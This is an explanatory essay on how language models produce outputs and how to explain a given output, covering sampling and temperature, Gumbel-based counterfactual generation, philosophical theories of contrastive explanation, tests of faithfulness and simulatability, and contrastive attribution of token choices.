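# Explaining why a language model produced a particular output

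## How a language model produces an output, and what an explanation of it can be about

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these programs to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Sometimes the program produces something nobody expected, such as a citation of a court case that never took place, or a command that deletes a file the user wanted to keep. People who ask why may want to know what in the request triggered the behaviour, what happened inside the program, or whether it will happen again. Some ask the model itself and read its reply. Computer scientists study these questions in a field called explainable AI, and philosophers of science were debating what counts as an explanation long before language models existed.

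In what follows, "output" means the text or action that a model produced on one occasion.

### From prompt to output

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model produces text in a loop. A neural network takes in the prompt (the text the user supplies) and whatever the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and repeats these steps until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. The model keeps nothing from one round to the next except the text.

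The probabilities come from scores. For each possible next token t the network computes a number, positive or negative, which is the token's logit, ℓ(t). A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(t) = exp(ℓ(t)/τ) / Σ exp(ℓ(s)/τ), where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary.

Here τ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. In an invented example, the prompt is "The postman avoids that house because the dog keeps", and only two continuations are possible: "barking", with a logit of 2, and "biting", with a logit of 1. At temperature 1, softmax gives "barking" a probability of 73% and "biting" 27%. The probability of "biting" falls to 12% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 38% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token is chosen every time, so the same prompt yields the same output, at least approximately.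 Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before sampling, keeping only the k most probable ones (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-p).

Training determines which logits the network computes. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's billions of internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the network into a usable assistant. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, single out reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgements and examples of good answers guide further adjustments. An explanation may trace an output to either stage. A high score for "biting" after "postman" presumably reflects the many jokes about dogs and postmen in the pre-training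 text, whereas a polite refusal more likely comes partly from post-training.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The same loop produces this text token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. Atakishiyev and colleagues call it unclear whether the chain of thought also describes what influenced the answer.

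An agent is a language model inside a program that treats some of the model's text as commands. When the model writes a command to search the web or delete a file, the program carries it out with the relevant tool and adds the result to the text. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that such an agent's actions are implicit in strings and don't come from a fixed list, as a chess program's moves do. A command to delete a file is therefore a sequence of sampled tokens with a probability, like any other output. One complication with agents is that an unlikely token early in a task changes the text on which every later step depends, so two runs from the same prompt can end with very different results.

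### The draw, the probability and the tendency

Someone who asks why the model wrote "biting" may want to know why this particular draw produced the less probable word. They may instead want to know why the model gave "biting" a probability as high as 27% after this prompt. Or they may want to know where a broader tendency comes from, if the model portrays dogs as dangerous across thousands of prompts about them.

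The evidence for each is different. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the operator reruns the same task a hundred times and sees three deletions. A log of the original run records the draw. The reruns give a rough estimate of the probability for that prompt but almost no evidence about the tendency, which the operator would need many different tasks to measure. Rewording the prompt might reduce the 3% to zero and leave the model just as prone to delete files elsewhere, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the tendency was gone. The opposite mistake is probably more common. A reader sees one startling transcript and attributes it to the model's settled character, when a second run would have gone differently.

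Almost every long output is improbable word for word. If a reply has 200 tokens and each had a probability of 90%, the chance of that exact reply was less than one in a billion. But people usually want an explanation of some feature of the output, such as a refusal or the wrong city, and that feature can be close to certain even when the exact wording is unlikely.

### Explaining an improbable output

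Philosophers have long disagreed about whether improbable events can be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the main positions. Carl Hempel, whose covering-law view shaped the debate, held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. When the relevant law is only statistical, the explanation has to give the event a high probability. For example, if most patients with a streptococcus infection recover after penicillin, that law and the fact that Jones took penicillin together explain his recovery, but if fewer than half recover, they do not.

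Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, chose statistical relevance over high probability as the basis for explanation. On his account, one explains Jones's recovery by giving the recovery rate among all patients, dividing the patients by every factor that changes the rate (treated or untreated, resistant strain or not), giving the rate in each group, and saying which group Jones belongs to. The explanation holds whether that group's rate is high or low. Salmon accepted that the same information would have explained why Jones did not recover, though he admitted that many would find this odd. He reasoned that when a process is truly a matter of chance, nothing further distinguishes the likely outcome from the unlikely one, so we understand both equally well.

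Railton (1989) added that physics and biology are full of accepted explanations of events that had a low probability given the initial conditions, and that Hempel's rule would reject all of them. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton proposes first deriving the event's probability from laws, then noting that the event happened by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more austere option for quantum mechanics, which is that perhaps a statistical theory explains only the probabilities, and the individual outcomes have no explanation.

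Hempel's rule gives no explanation of "biting", which had a probability of 27%. Salmon would list the features of the prompt that raise or lower that probability. Railton would derive the 27% from the network's computation and add that the sampler happened to pick the word. Language models suit Railton's method unusually well because anyone with access to the network can calculate the probability exactly, which a doctor can never do for Jones.

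They fit less well in another respect, because Railton meant his account for irreducible chance, and a computer's random numbers are normally not random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) explains that the sampler relies on a deterministic procedure that starts from an arbitrary value, such as the time of day, and produces numbers that look random. So there usually is a further fact that settles the choice between "biting" and "barking" on this occasion. But that fact concerns the starting value, which has no connection with dogs, the prompt or anything the model learned, and knowing it would not help anyone decide whether to trust the model tomorrow. Beckers concludes that one should treat the sampler as if it were truly random, and for explanation that seems right. The probability is then the main thing to explain, and one can acknowledge the draw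 without trying to explain it further.

### What would have happened on the same draw

It is still useful to ask of a particular draw whether the model would have written "biting" if the prompt had been a little different. Running the changed prompt does not settle this, because each run makes a new random draw, which could produce a different word even with the original prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention changes the system and yields new, unrelated samples, while a counterfactual concerns how one past event would have gone, so working it out requires keeping the randomness the same.

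That requires separating the luck from everything else, which a construction called the Gumbel-max trick does. For each token, draw a random number g(t) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the chance of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Add the number to the token's logit and take the largest sum:

output = the token t for which ℓ(t) + g(t) is largest.

This rule provably selects each token with exactly the probability softmax gives it. Because all the randomness is now in the noise values g(t), one can store them, change the logits and run the comparison again with the same noise.

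In the dog example, suppose the noise is 0.1 for "barking" and 1.6 for "biting". The sums are then 2.1 and 2.6, so the model outputs "biting", even though "barking" was more likely. Now suppose that changing "avoids" in the prompt to "dislikes" lowers the logit of "biting" by 0.6 and leaves the logit of "barking" unchanged. With the same noise, the sums are 2.1 and 2.0, so the model outputs "barking". The edit was decisive for this draw, but its effect on the probabilities was modest, since the probability of "biting" fell only from 27% to 17%.

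Usually nobody has stored the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues give a procedure for inferring it from a finished text, which is to sample noise values at random from those that would have produced the text. This gives a range of possible values. If all we know is that "biting" came out, then its noise exceeded that of "barking" by more than 1. The edit changes the result only if the gap was below 1.6, which is the case in about three in eight of the draws that produce "biting".

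Chatzi and colleagues tried the method with stored noise on Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had written a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there, once with new noise and once with the stored noise. With new noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the stored noise, it followed the original for several sentences before diverging towards a happy ending in which Maeve gets her lost love back. Because the noise was the same as in the original, the name change alone caused the different ending. In a larger test with 2,000 user questions and two models, continuations with the stored noise stayed measurably closer to the original text than ordinary reruns did.

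Researchers can hold the noise fixed while they alter the model itself. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had mentioned Paris. About 55% now said Rome, and the rest still said Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. More recently, *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applied the technique to student writing, replaying the noise behind a piece of work with a prompt that asks for a different mark, to get a better or worse version that is otherwise similar.

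These counterfactual results depend on how the model's randomness works, which its outputs do not reveal. For example, two prompts might each get "yes" half the time from a sampler that flips a coin. Heads could mean "yes" for both prompts, or "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The probabilities are the same in both designs, but on the same flip, the model would give both prompts the same answer in the first design and different answers in the second. Beckers proves the point with an example of this form. Chatzi and colleagues concede it, but defend the Gumbel rule for its stability, since it keeps the original token unless the change makes that token relatively less likely.

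Beckers prefers what he calls the simple semantics, in which one finds out what the model might have written by running it on the changed prompt any number of times. If the model originally wrote "biting", the chance that it would also have written it after the edit is 17% under this rule, compared with 62% under the Gumbel rule. Beckers grants that a bias towards the original text is useful for some purposes. But he thinks it is a handicap for explanation, where the aim is to find small changes to the prompt that lead to a very different output, because the bias makes those changes harder to find.

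Pona and colleagues raise a different objection. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know whether it would have been as cautious with a lion, but in the lion scene option 2 means facing the animal. A method that favours the original token favours "2", and so predicts that an agent that has just been cautious will be reckless. They propose carrying over the meaning of the action instead of the token, which requires a person or another model to identify that meaning.

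For most purposes, rerunning a changed prompt many times is safer, because it works on commercial models whose samplers outsiders can't access and requires no assumptions about the noise. The Gumbel construction is useful for questions about a single run, but its answer holds only under a particular assumption about how the sampler works.

### Kinds of explanation, and a test for all of them

Explanations of outputs come in several forms. A contrastive explanation accounts for why the model produced this output rather than a stated alternative, called the foil. Attribution divides the credit for an output among the words of the prompt or the components inside the network. A counterfactual edit tests whether the output changes when the investigator changes the prompt or the setting. A general-regularity explanation presents the output as an instance of a pattern across many outputs or models.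 A self-explanation is the model's statement of why it produced the output. An intentional explanation cites beliefs, goals or intentions, much as explanations of people's actions do. Some philosophers defend this way of speaking wherever it predicts behaviour well.

Any of these explanations can sound right and be wrong. If asked why it wrote "biting", the model may well reply that dogs are known for biting postmen, which is plausible. But if replacing "postman" with "plumber" doesn't change the logits, while replacing "avoids" does, the reply cites something that didn't influence the output. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reports what influenced the output, while plausibility is the extent to which it convinces a reader. Plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness, because the account of dogs and postmen would be just as convincing whether or not "postman" had influenced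 the output.

Checking faithfulness directly would require a full account of what influenced the output, and if we had that, we would hardly need the explanation. Researchers therefore often measure counterfactual simulatability, which is easier to assess and is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a version in which a person reads an input, the model's output and the explanation, then infers the output for a new input or says there is no basis for inferring it. A good explanation should be general, meaning that it bears on inputs beyond the one it came with, and precise, meaning that the inferences match the model's actual outputs.

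A high score on such a test might owe nothing to the explanation, because people can guess a good deal from the output alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by asking twice. The predictor P sees the original input x, the answer y and a new input x′, and guesses; then it guesses again with the explanation e added:

guess 1 = P(x, y, x′)
guess 2 = P(x, y, e, x′)

If 60 guesses in a hundred are right without the explanation and 75 are right with it, the explanation raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. The procedure works for any e that someone can put into words, and the paper uses it to compare attributions written as sentences with models' own accounts of their answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows the same two steps with human users and with language models as predictors. It treats simulatability as a special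 case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model rather than an arbitrary program.

An explanation can still pass the test while naming the wrong cause. If every test sentence that mentions a postman also contains "avoids", the explanation "the model writes 'biting' about postmen" will predict the output well even if "avoids" is the real cause. The error shows up only on inputs that contain one word without the other, so the result depends heavily on who picks the inputs and how. Sampling also limits how accurate predictions can be. Someone who knew the logits in the dog example exactly would guess "barking" every time and be wrong on 27% of the draws. To keep this randomness from lowering a perfect explanation's score, experimenters can run the model at temperature zero, or ask the predictor for a probability and compare it with the share of reruns in which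 the word appears.

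## Choosing the contrast: this output rather than the expected one

An explanation can be faithful and help people predict a model's outputs, but still answer a different question from the one asked. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) retells a well-known example in which a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks. Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. That explains why he robs banks rather than bakeries, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than living honestly.

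Most why-questions have the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q is the foil, although people tend to say only the first half. When a priest asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. People ask why when something differs from what they expected, so the foil for a language model's output is usually what the person asking thought the model would do.

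### From the foil to the cause

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question is incomplete until we know its contrast class, the set of alternatives that could have come true but did not. Gijsbers repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question may be why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. "He was hungry" would explain why he didn't throw it away. It doesn't explain why he passed over the other fruit, and it explains why Adam ate it rather than Satan only if Satan was not hungry. "Why did the assistant email my boss?" is similarly ambiguous, since the person may have expected a phone message, a different recipient or no message at all.

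Once the foil is clear, we can look for an answer using what is now called the difference condition, which Lipton proposed in *Making a Difference*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events that ended without Q. In Lipton's example, Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, this explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but does not explain why he developed it and Jones did not.

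Sutton's answer meets the condition for his own foil, because banks hold a lot of money and bakeries do not. It fails for the priest's foil, because honest people also live near banks full of money, so the money does not distinguish their history from Sutton's.

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, also distinguishes contrastive why-questions from plain ones, but his rule is looser. He asks for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis once visited Monash University rather than Oxford, and he explained this by the invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that the rule would still accept this explanation if Oxford had invited him too, although the Monash invitation would then not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. It is easy to make the same mistake when explaining a model's output. Suppose a prompt contains two web pages about a museum, one giving the opening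 time as nine and the other as ten, and the model answers "nine". Citing the page that gives nine doesn't explain why the model answered nine rather than ten, because the other page supported ten just as well. A better explanation would cite a difference between the pages, such as which came first.

When sampling decides between two words, there may be no useful cause that meets the difference condition. In the postman example, the prompt and the network were the same whichever word came out, so neither explains why one draw gave "biting" rather than "barking". They can explain a difference in probability, such as why "biting" became less likely when "dislikes" replaced "avoids". So when an output is surprising, it makes sense to rerun the prompt a few times before looking for a contrastive cause.

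Lipton also explains why people use foils when they could ask for a complete explanation. He imagines that his car is belching black smoke and God gives him a full derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. This might not help him repair the car, because many of the causes in the derivation also make it run. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Anyone with access to a language model's internal numbers can get something close to the full derivation by writing out every calculation behind a logit. But most of those calculations would also have occurred if the model had produced the expected output, so listing them doesn't show what went wrong.

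### One output and five expectations

In an invented example, a tenant in Lyon uses a translation app built on a language model. She pastes in a letter that begins "Hi Paul" and asks for the heating to be repaired. The French version addresses Paul as "tu", the form for friends and family, but he is her landlord and she wanted the formal "vous". Before every letter, the app inserts an instruction, hidden from users, to return only the translation. Reruns produce "tu" nearly every time, so the first result was not due to chance.

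She may be comparing the output with what the same model did on a similar prompt. Last month, the app used "vous" in another letter to Paul, which began "Dear Mr Martin". The model, the hidden instruction and the recipient were the same both times, so the greeting is the obvious candidate for the cause. She can check by changing the greeting and running the letter again, much as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by changing the feature of the prompt that they cite. Since the choice is between two short words, someone with access to the network could also compare the two words' logits.

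A customer who has used the app for years may instead expect it to behave like an earlier version. Suppose the previous version of the model, given the same letter, wrote "vous". The greeting can't explain this contrast, because both versions received "Hi Paul". The cause must be something the developer changed between versions. Perhaps the new version's post-training included many more informal messages.

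The tenant may also be comparing the app with a competent human translator. The translator would have written "vous", because the tenant would have mentioned that Paul was her landlord. The app received the letter but no information about Paul, so the relevant cause is that the prompt didn't say he was her landlord.

Fourth, she may have read the developer's specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Suppose it requires the model to ask the user a question whenever a request is ambiguous. The foil is then the question "Is Paul a friend?" rather than a letter with "vous". The same model does ask this question when it gets the same letter in the developer's own chat window. Unlike the chat window, the app includes an instruction to return only the translation, which explains why the model didn't ask.

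Finally, she might try another company's model and get "vous". This shows that the letter does not force every model to write "tu", but it reveals little about the cause, because the two models differ in their training text, post-training and size, and she can't tell which difference mattered. Lipton leaves open what an explanation should cite when several causes differ at once. A comparison with another model is therefore usually the least informative of the five, though it is one of the easiest to make.

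The greeting, the update, the missing information and the hidden instruction can all be causes of the same "tu". Each needs a different fix. The tenant can change the greeting or say who Paul is, but only the developer can revise the update, and only the app's maker can remove the instruction.

Explanations that cite something missing need particular care. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock note in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* that people commonly explain events by things that did not happen. But the list of such things is endless. The tenant's prompt also lacked Paul's age, his surname and any instruction to use "vous". Gijsbers gives the absurd example of a man who falls past an office window partly because no benevolent angel was there to catch him. A foil shortens the list. If we compare the app with a human translator, we look for what the translator would have heard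 and the app did not receive.

The specification raises a different problem, because the behaviour it describes may never have occurred. Lipton concedes that the difference condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. For the tenant, the chat window provides the second case. If the model never asked such questions anywhere, an investigator would first have to find a prompt that made it ask, for example by editing the original prompt.

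### Working out which foil someone means

People seldom state their foils, so whoever answers has to infer them. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Miller surveyed social science research on explanation and suggested that its most important lesson for builders of explainable AI may be that explanations are contrastive. Some of the reasons for applying this lesson to AI are practical. The foil reveals what the person expected, and so what they do not yet understand. A contrastive answer is also easier to give and to follow than a complete causal history.

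Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer an unstated foil. They recruited 200 people and wrote five short scenarios in three versions each. In one scenario, Sally and Frank are in a room, and Sally opens the window. The versions differ in who wants cooler air, whether the window or the air conditioning would cool the room better, and whether it is hotter inside or outside.

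Each person read all 15 vignettes but answered only one type of question, always with three options. One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. The other three groups judged the corresponding events. One said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did, another said which event was closest to what happened, and the last said what could have happened instead.

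The researchers then compared how often each group chose each option. People's choices of foil correlated at .82 with judgements of what could have happened instead, at .62 with closeness and at .58 with predictions of what would happen next. In a separate analysis of individual choices, judgements of what could have happened instead were again the best predictor, while predictions made beforehand did worse than assuming that people chose evenly among the three options.

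Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people infer the foil from what seems surprising once they know the outcome. In one version of the scenario, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window, so a reader might expect Frank to act. A reader who then learns that Sally opened the window may suppose that she was hot too, or was doing Frank a favour, and would naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. Something similar probably happened to the tenant, who expected a good translation and didn't think about pronouns until she saw "tu".

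The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. Judgements of what would happen next and of what could have happened instead correlated at .86, so their effects are hard to separate. The wording may also have increased the lead, because the foils were phrased with "instead of" and the best predictor came from a question about what could have happened "instead". Besch and Gerstenberg acknowledge that they used few scenarios and offered ready-made foils. Written questions also lack the spoken stress that can make the foil clear, as in "Why did *Sally* open the window?"

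They gave the same questions to four language models and drew 50 answers to each question about each vignette. The table shows how much of the variation in chosen foils was accounted for by judgements of what could have happened instead, and how often a model's most common foil was also the most common among people.

| | Variation accounted for | Same top foil as people, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
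| People | 67% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 37% | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 5 |

Random guessing among three options would match people on about five vignettes, so Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance. The two larger models often chose the same foil as people, but their choices poorly matched their own judgements of what could have happened instead. In an analysis of the individual answers, none of the three types of judgement predicted any model's foils better than an even split.

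Besch and Gerstenberg also measured how well each model's spread of answers matched the human spread, where a lower score is better. One half of the human participants predicted the other half with a score of 0.86, while the four models scored between 1.65 and 2.63. All four did worse than an even split among the options, which would have scored 1.10. This is probably because the models gave the same answer in most of the 50 draws, even for vignettes on which people disagreed.

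A model asked "why did you do that?" can therefore fail by giving a false account of what influenced the output, or a true account that addresses the wrong foil. If the app replied that it wrote "tu" because French has two words for "you" and it had to choose one, that would be true but wouldn't answer the tenant's question. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they question a chatbot. Asking "Why did you write 'tu' rather than 'vous'?" removes most of the guesswork, although the answer could still be unfaithful.

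Current systems would probably do better than the experiment suggests. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not write a chain of thought first, and newer models have overtaken all four. But real conversations are harder in one respect. The participants were told to assume that the questioner knew what they knew, whereas the tenant has never seen the app's hidden instruction.

### What the listener already believes

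Even when the explainer knows the foil, an explanation is not good enough if it cites a fact the listener already knows. In *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026) propose a definition inspired by counterfactual explanations, which cite something that would have changed the output if it had been different. They argue that a definition must also account for the listener's prior belief in each fact the explanation could cite.

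In the tenant's case, changing either the greeting or the hidden instruction would have changed the output. She wrote the greeting herself, so "your letter began 'Hi Paul'" gives her no new fact, but the instruction would be new to her. The programmer who wrote the instruction already knows about it but doesn't know how her letter began. Even so, the tenant may never have guessed that her greeting affected the pronoun, so telling her that it did could still be the most useful explanation.

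People easily adjust their explanations in this way. Shvo et al. (2020) cite experiments in which participants gave different explanations to different listeners, depending on what they thought each one believed. They add that such an explanation can fail if the speaker misjudges the listener's beliefs. Beyond the wording of the question, a model answering a stranger has little evidence of what that person believes.

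Mahon and colleagues argue that their definition helps show why good explanations of language-model outputs are hard to produce. One plausible reason is that many of the facts that would change an output concern numbers inside the network, and most listeners have no beliefs about those numbers and can't connect them to anything they know. Another is that a logit can be the sum of many small influences, none of which would have changed the output alone. Listing all of them makes an explanation too long to use, but listing only a few may suggest that those few were decisive.

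### Questions without a foil

Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil. Gijsbers discusses an argument by Humphreys and Markwick that someone could ask why a copper sample burned green without wondering why it was green rather than red. He extends the example to a person who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every contrast offered, including a flame of another colour and some other green object. Naming the absence of a green flame as the foil only restates the question.

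Gijsbers answers that such a person is asking for everything that made a difference to the flame. Nobody could give that explanation, since it would have to cover the flame's entire causal history. He therefore regards contrastive explanations as fragments of a complete explanation that we never have, and thinks the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "explanation".

This seems right for language models too. A reader who enjoys a model's poem and asks where it came from may have no other poem in mind. We can still offer fragments of an explanation, for example that the prompt asked for rhyme and that the harbour image came from the user's previous message. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats loan applications may also have no foil, and a general pattern would probably help her more than a contrast about one applicant.

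If contrasts are treated as fragments, a contrastive explanation can also be true without explaining what the person asking wants to know. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he preferred contemporary plays, but that preference doesn't explain why he went out at all. In Gijsbers's example, a man who keeps stabbing his own hand explains that putting it in a fire would hurt more. Likewise, if an agent deletes a folder whose name appeared in the prompt, the name's presence there may explain why it deleted that folder rather than the next one, but the owner probably wants to know why it deleted anything.

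### False expectations and the choice of whom to blame

A foil can also rest on a mistake. Suppose a user asks why the model gave Canberra as the capital of Australia rather than Sydney. It would be reasonable to answer that Canberra appears as the capital far more often in the training text, but the user most needs to hear that Canberra is the capital. Without that, the user might think the model made an error. Besch and Gerstenberg cite work by Buçinca and colleagues (2025), who found that contrastive explanations can improve people's own decisions when they address a misconception the person is likely to have. It therefore helps to check whether the user's expectation was reasonable before explaining why the model did not meet it.

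The choice of foil also affects who seems to be at fault. In an example Lipton takes from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, an Indian peasant attributes a famine to drought, while a World Health Organization official attributes it to the government's failure to store enough food. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries that had a drought. Both explanations are true, but only the second directs attention to the government.

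The app's maker could compare the letter with last month's and point to the tenant's greeting, or compare it with the earlier version and point to the developer. The tenant could compare it with the chat window's output and point to the app's hidden instruction. None of these explanations would be false. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that explainers may prefer foils for which they have a coherent answer, though they did not test this. A company explaining its own product also has an obvious interest in choosing some foils over others.

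The difference condition identifies causes but doesn't determine whether anyone is to blame. The tenant's greeting helped to produce "tu", but she did nothing wrong by writing "Hi Paul" to her landlord. Calling the hidden instruction a fault also requires a standard that the app should have met. Besch and Gerstenberg cite Kominsky and Phillips (2019), who argue that people explaining an event favour alternatives in which everyone follows the norms. If so, a person harmed by an output probably wants to know why the model did not do what it should have done. The specification and the competent human are then better foils than last month's output, unless she says otherwise. An explainer who uses a different foil should say which one, so that she can see whether the answer addresses her question.

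## Tracing a choice between two words to the prompt and to the model's internals

Once the tenant has made clear that she is asking why the model chose "tu" rather than "vous", her question concerns two tokens, and the network computed a logit for each. Someone with access to the network can use attribution to try to work out what made one logit larger than the other. Attribution doesn't require a foil, but a foil makes the result much easier to interpret because it removes whatever supported both words equally.

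### What cancels in a comparison

Softmax divides every token's score by the same sum over the vocabulary, so that sum disappears when we divide one probability by another. If t is the token the model produced and f is the foil, then at temperature 1

log(P(t) / P(f)) = ℓ(t) − ℓ(f).

To explain why the model produced t rather than f, we therefore only have to explain the difference between their logits and can ignore the tens of thousands of other tokens. Anything that raises both logits by the same amount leaves this difference unchanged.

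Suppose a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and the foil is "crying". The table shows how much three words of the prompt contribute to each logit, using invented numbers. The other words contribute nothing.

| Word | To "barking" | To "crying" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| dog | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| from | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

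If we explain "barking" on its own, "from" gets the most credit. It deserves some, since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" also ends in "-ing". In the last column, "from" gets almost no credit, and "dog" accounts for the whole preference for "barking" over "crying". A logit difference of 2.2 means odds of about 9 to 1, because e^2.2 ≈ 9.

The prompt comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022), which introduced this kind of attribution for language models and reported the same pattern in GPT-2. Without a foil, the word just before the output usually received the most credit. The foil "crying" highlighted "dog", while the foil "walking" highlighted "stop", presumably because people want barking to stop more often than they want walking to stop. This resembles Lipton's difference condition, except that a word can favour the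 output over the foil to varying degrees.

### Two ways to score a word

A real network doesn't come with a table of contributions, and its words interact, so researchers have to estimate them. The most direct method is input erasure, which blanks out one word and measures how far the logit falls. If x is the prompt and x∖i is the prompt with word i blanked out, the plain and contrastive scores are

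plain: E(i) = ℓ(t | x) − ℓ(t | x∖i)
contrastive: E*(i) = [ℓ(t | x) − ℓ(t | x∖i)] − [ℓ(f | x) − ℓ(f | x∖i)].

If blanking out "dog" lowers the logit of "barking" by 2.5 and that of "crying" by 0.2, the contrastive score of "dog" is the difference, 2.3. Erasure can miss a word's influence when another word gives the same information. In "Many teenagers were", both "Many" and "teenagers" signal a plural, so blanking out only one of them may change little.

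Erasure also needs a separate run for every word, which is slow for long prompts. Gradient-times-input estimates all the scores together. The network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the gradient ∇ᵢ gives the rate at which a logit would change if each number in word i's vector changed slightly. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding up the products (the dot below) gives

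plain: G(i) = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ ℓ(t)
contrastive: G*(i) = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ [ℓ(t) − ℓ(f)].

This treats the logit as changing in a straight line, so the estimate is poor where the true curve bends. With both methods, the contrastive score is the plain score for the output minus the plain score for the foil. Yin and Neubig adapted a third method, gradient norm. It adds up the sizes of the rates and ignores their signs, so it can show that a word mattered but not which of the two candidates it favoured.

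### Checking the scores against grammar

To test the scores, Yin and Neubig used sentences from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one respect, with one sentence of each pair ungrammatical. They chose sentences in which one earlier word should decide between two candidates. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Yin and Neubig ranked the earlier words by score and gave 1 point if the word that should decide came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on.

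These are GPT-2's average points on three of the 11 sentence types that Yin and Neubig report. The "random" column shows the result of ranking the words at random.

| Example, with foil | Random | Gradient-times-input, plain | Gradient-times-input, contrastive | Erasure, plain | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
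| This person shouldn't criticize this upset child / children | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Averaged over all types, the contrastive versions did better, but in the third row they did clearly worse. There the deciding word, "this", comes immediately before the noun. Plain gradient-times-input tends to credit the preceding word whatever it is, so its near-perfect score is probably luck. When an adjective separates the two words, as in the second row, the plain method does worse than a random ranking and the contrastive one does better. With most methods, using a foil helped more when the deciding word was farther from the output. Contrastive erasure's worse-than-random score in the third row is harder to explain. On GPT-Neo, a slightly larger model, the foil improved erasure's score on the same type of sentence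 from 0.55 to 0.76, so the problem may be specific to GPT-2.

The test also assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would choose. If GPT-2 wrote "themselves" because of "Many", a faithful attribution would score lower for crediting "Many". The results therefore partly measure how plausible an attribution seems to people.

Yin and Neubig then ran a user study in which ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. Some saw no explanation, and others saw words highlighted by one of the methods. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words and produced 4,000 guesses. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the sentences, so students couldn't succeed just by picking the correct word.

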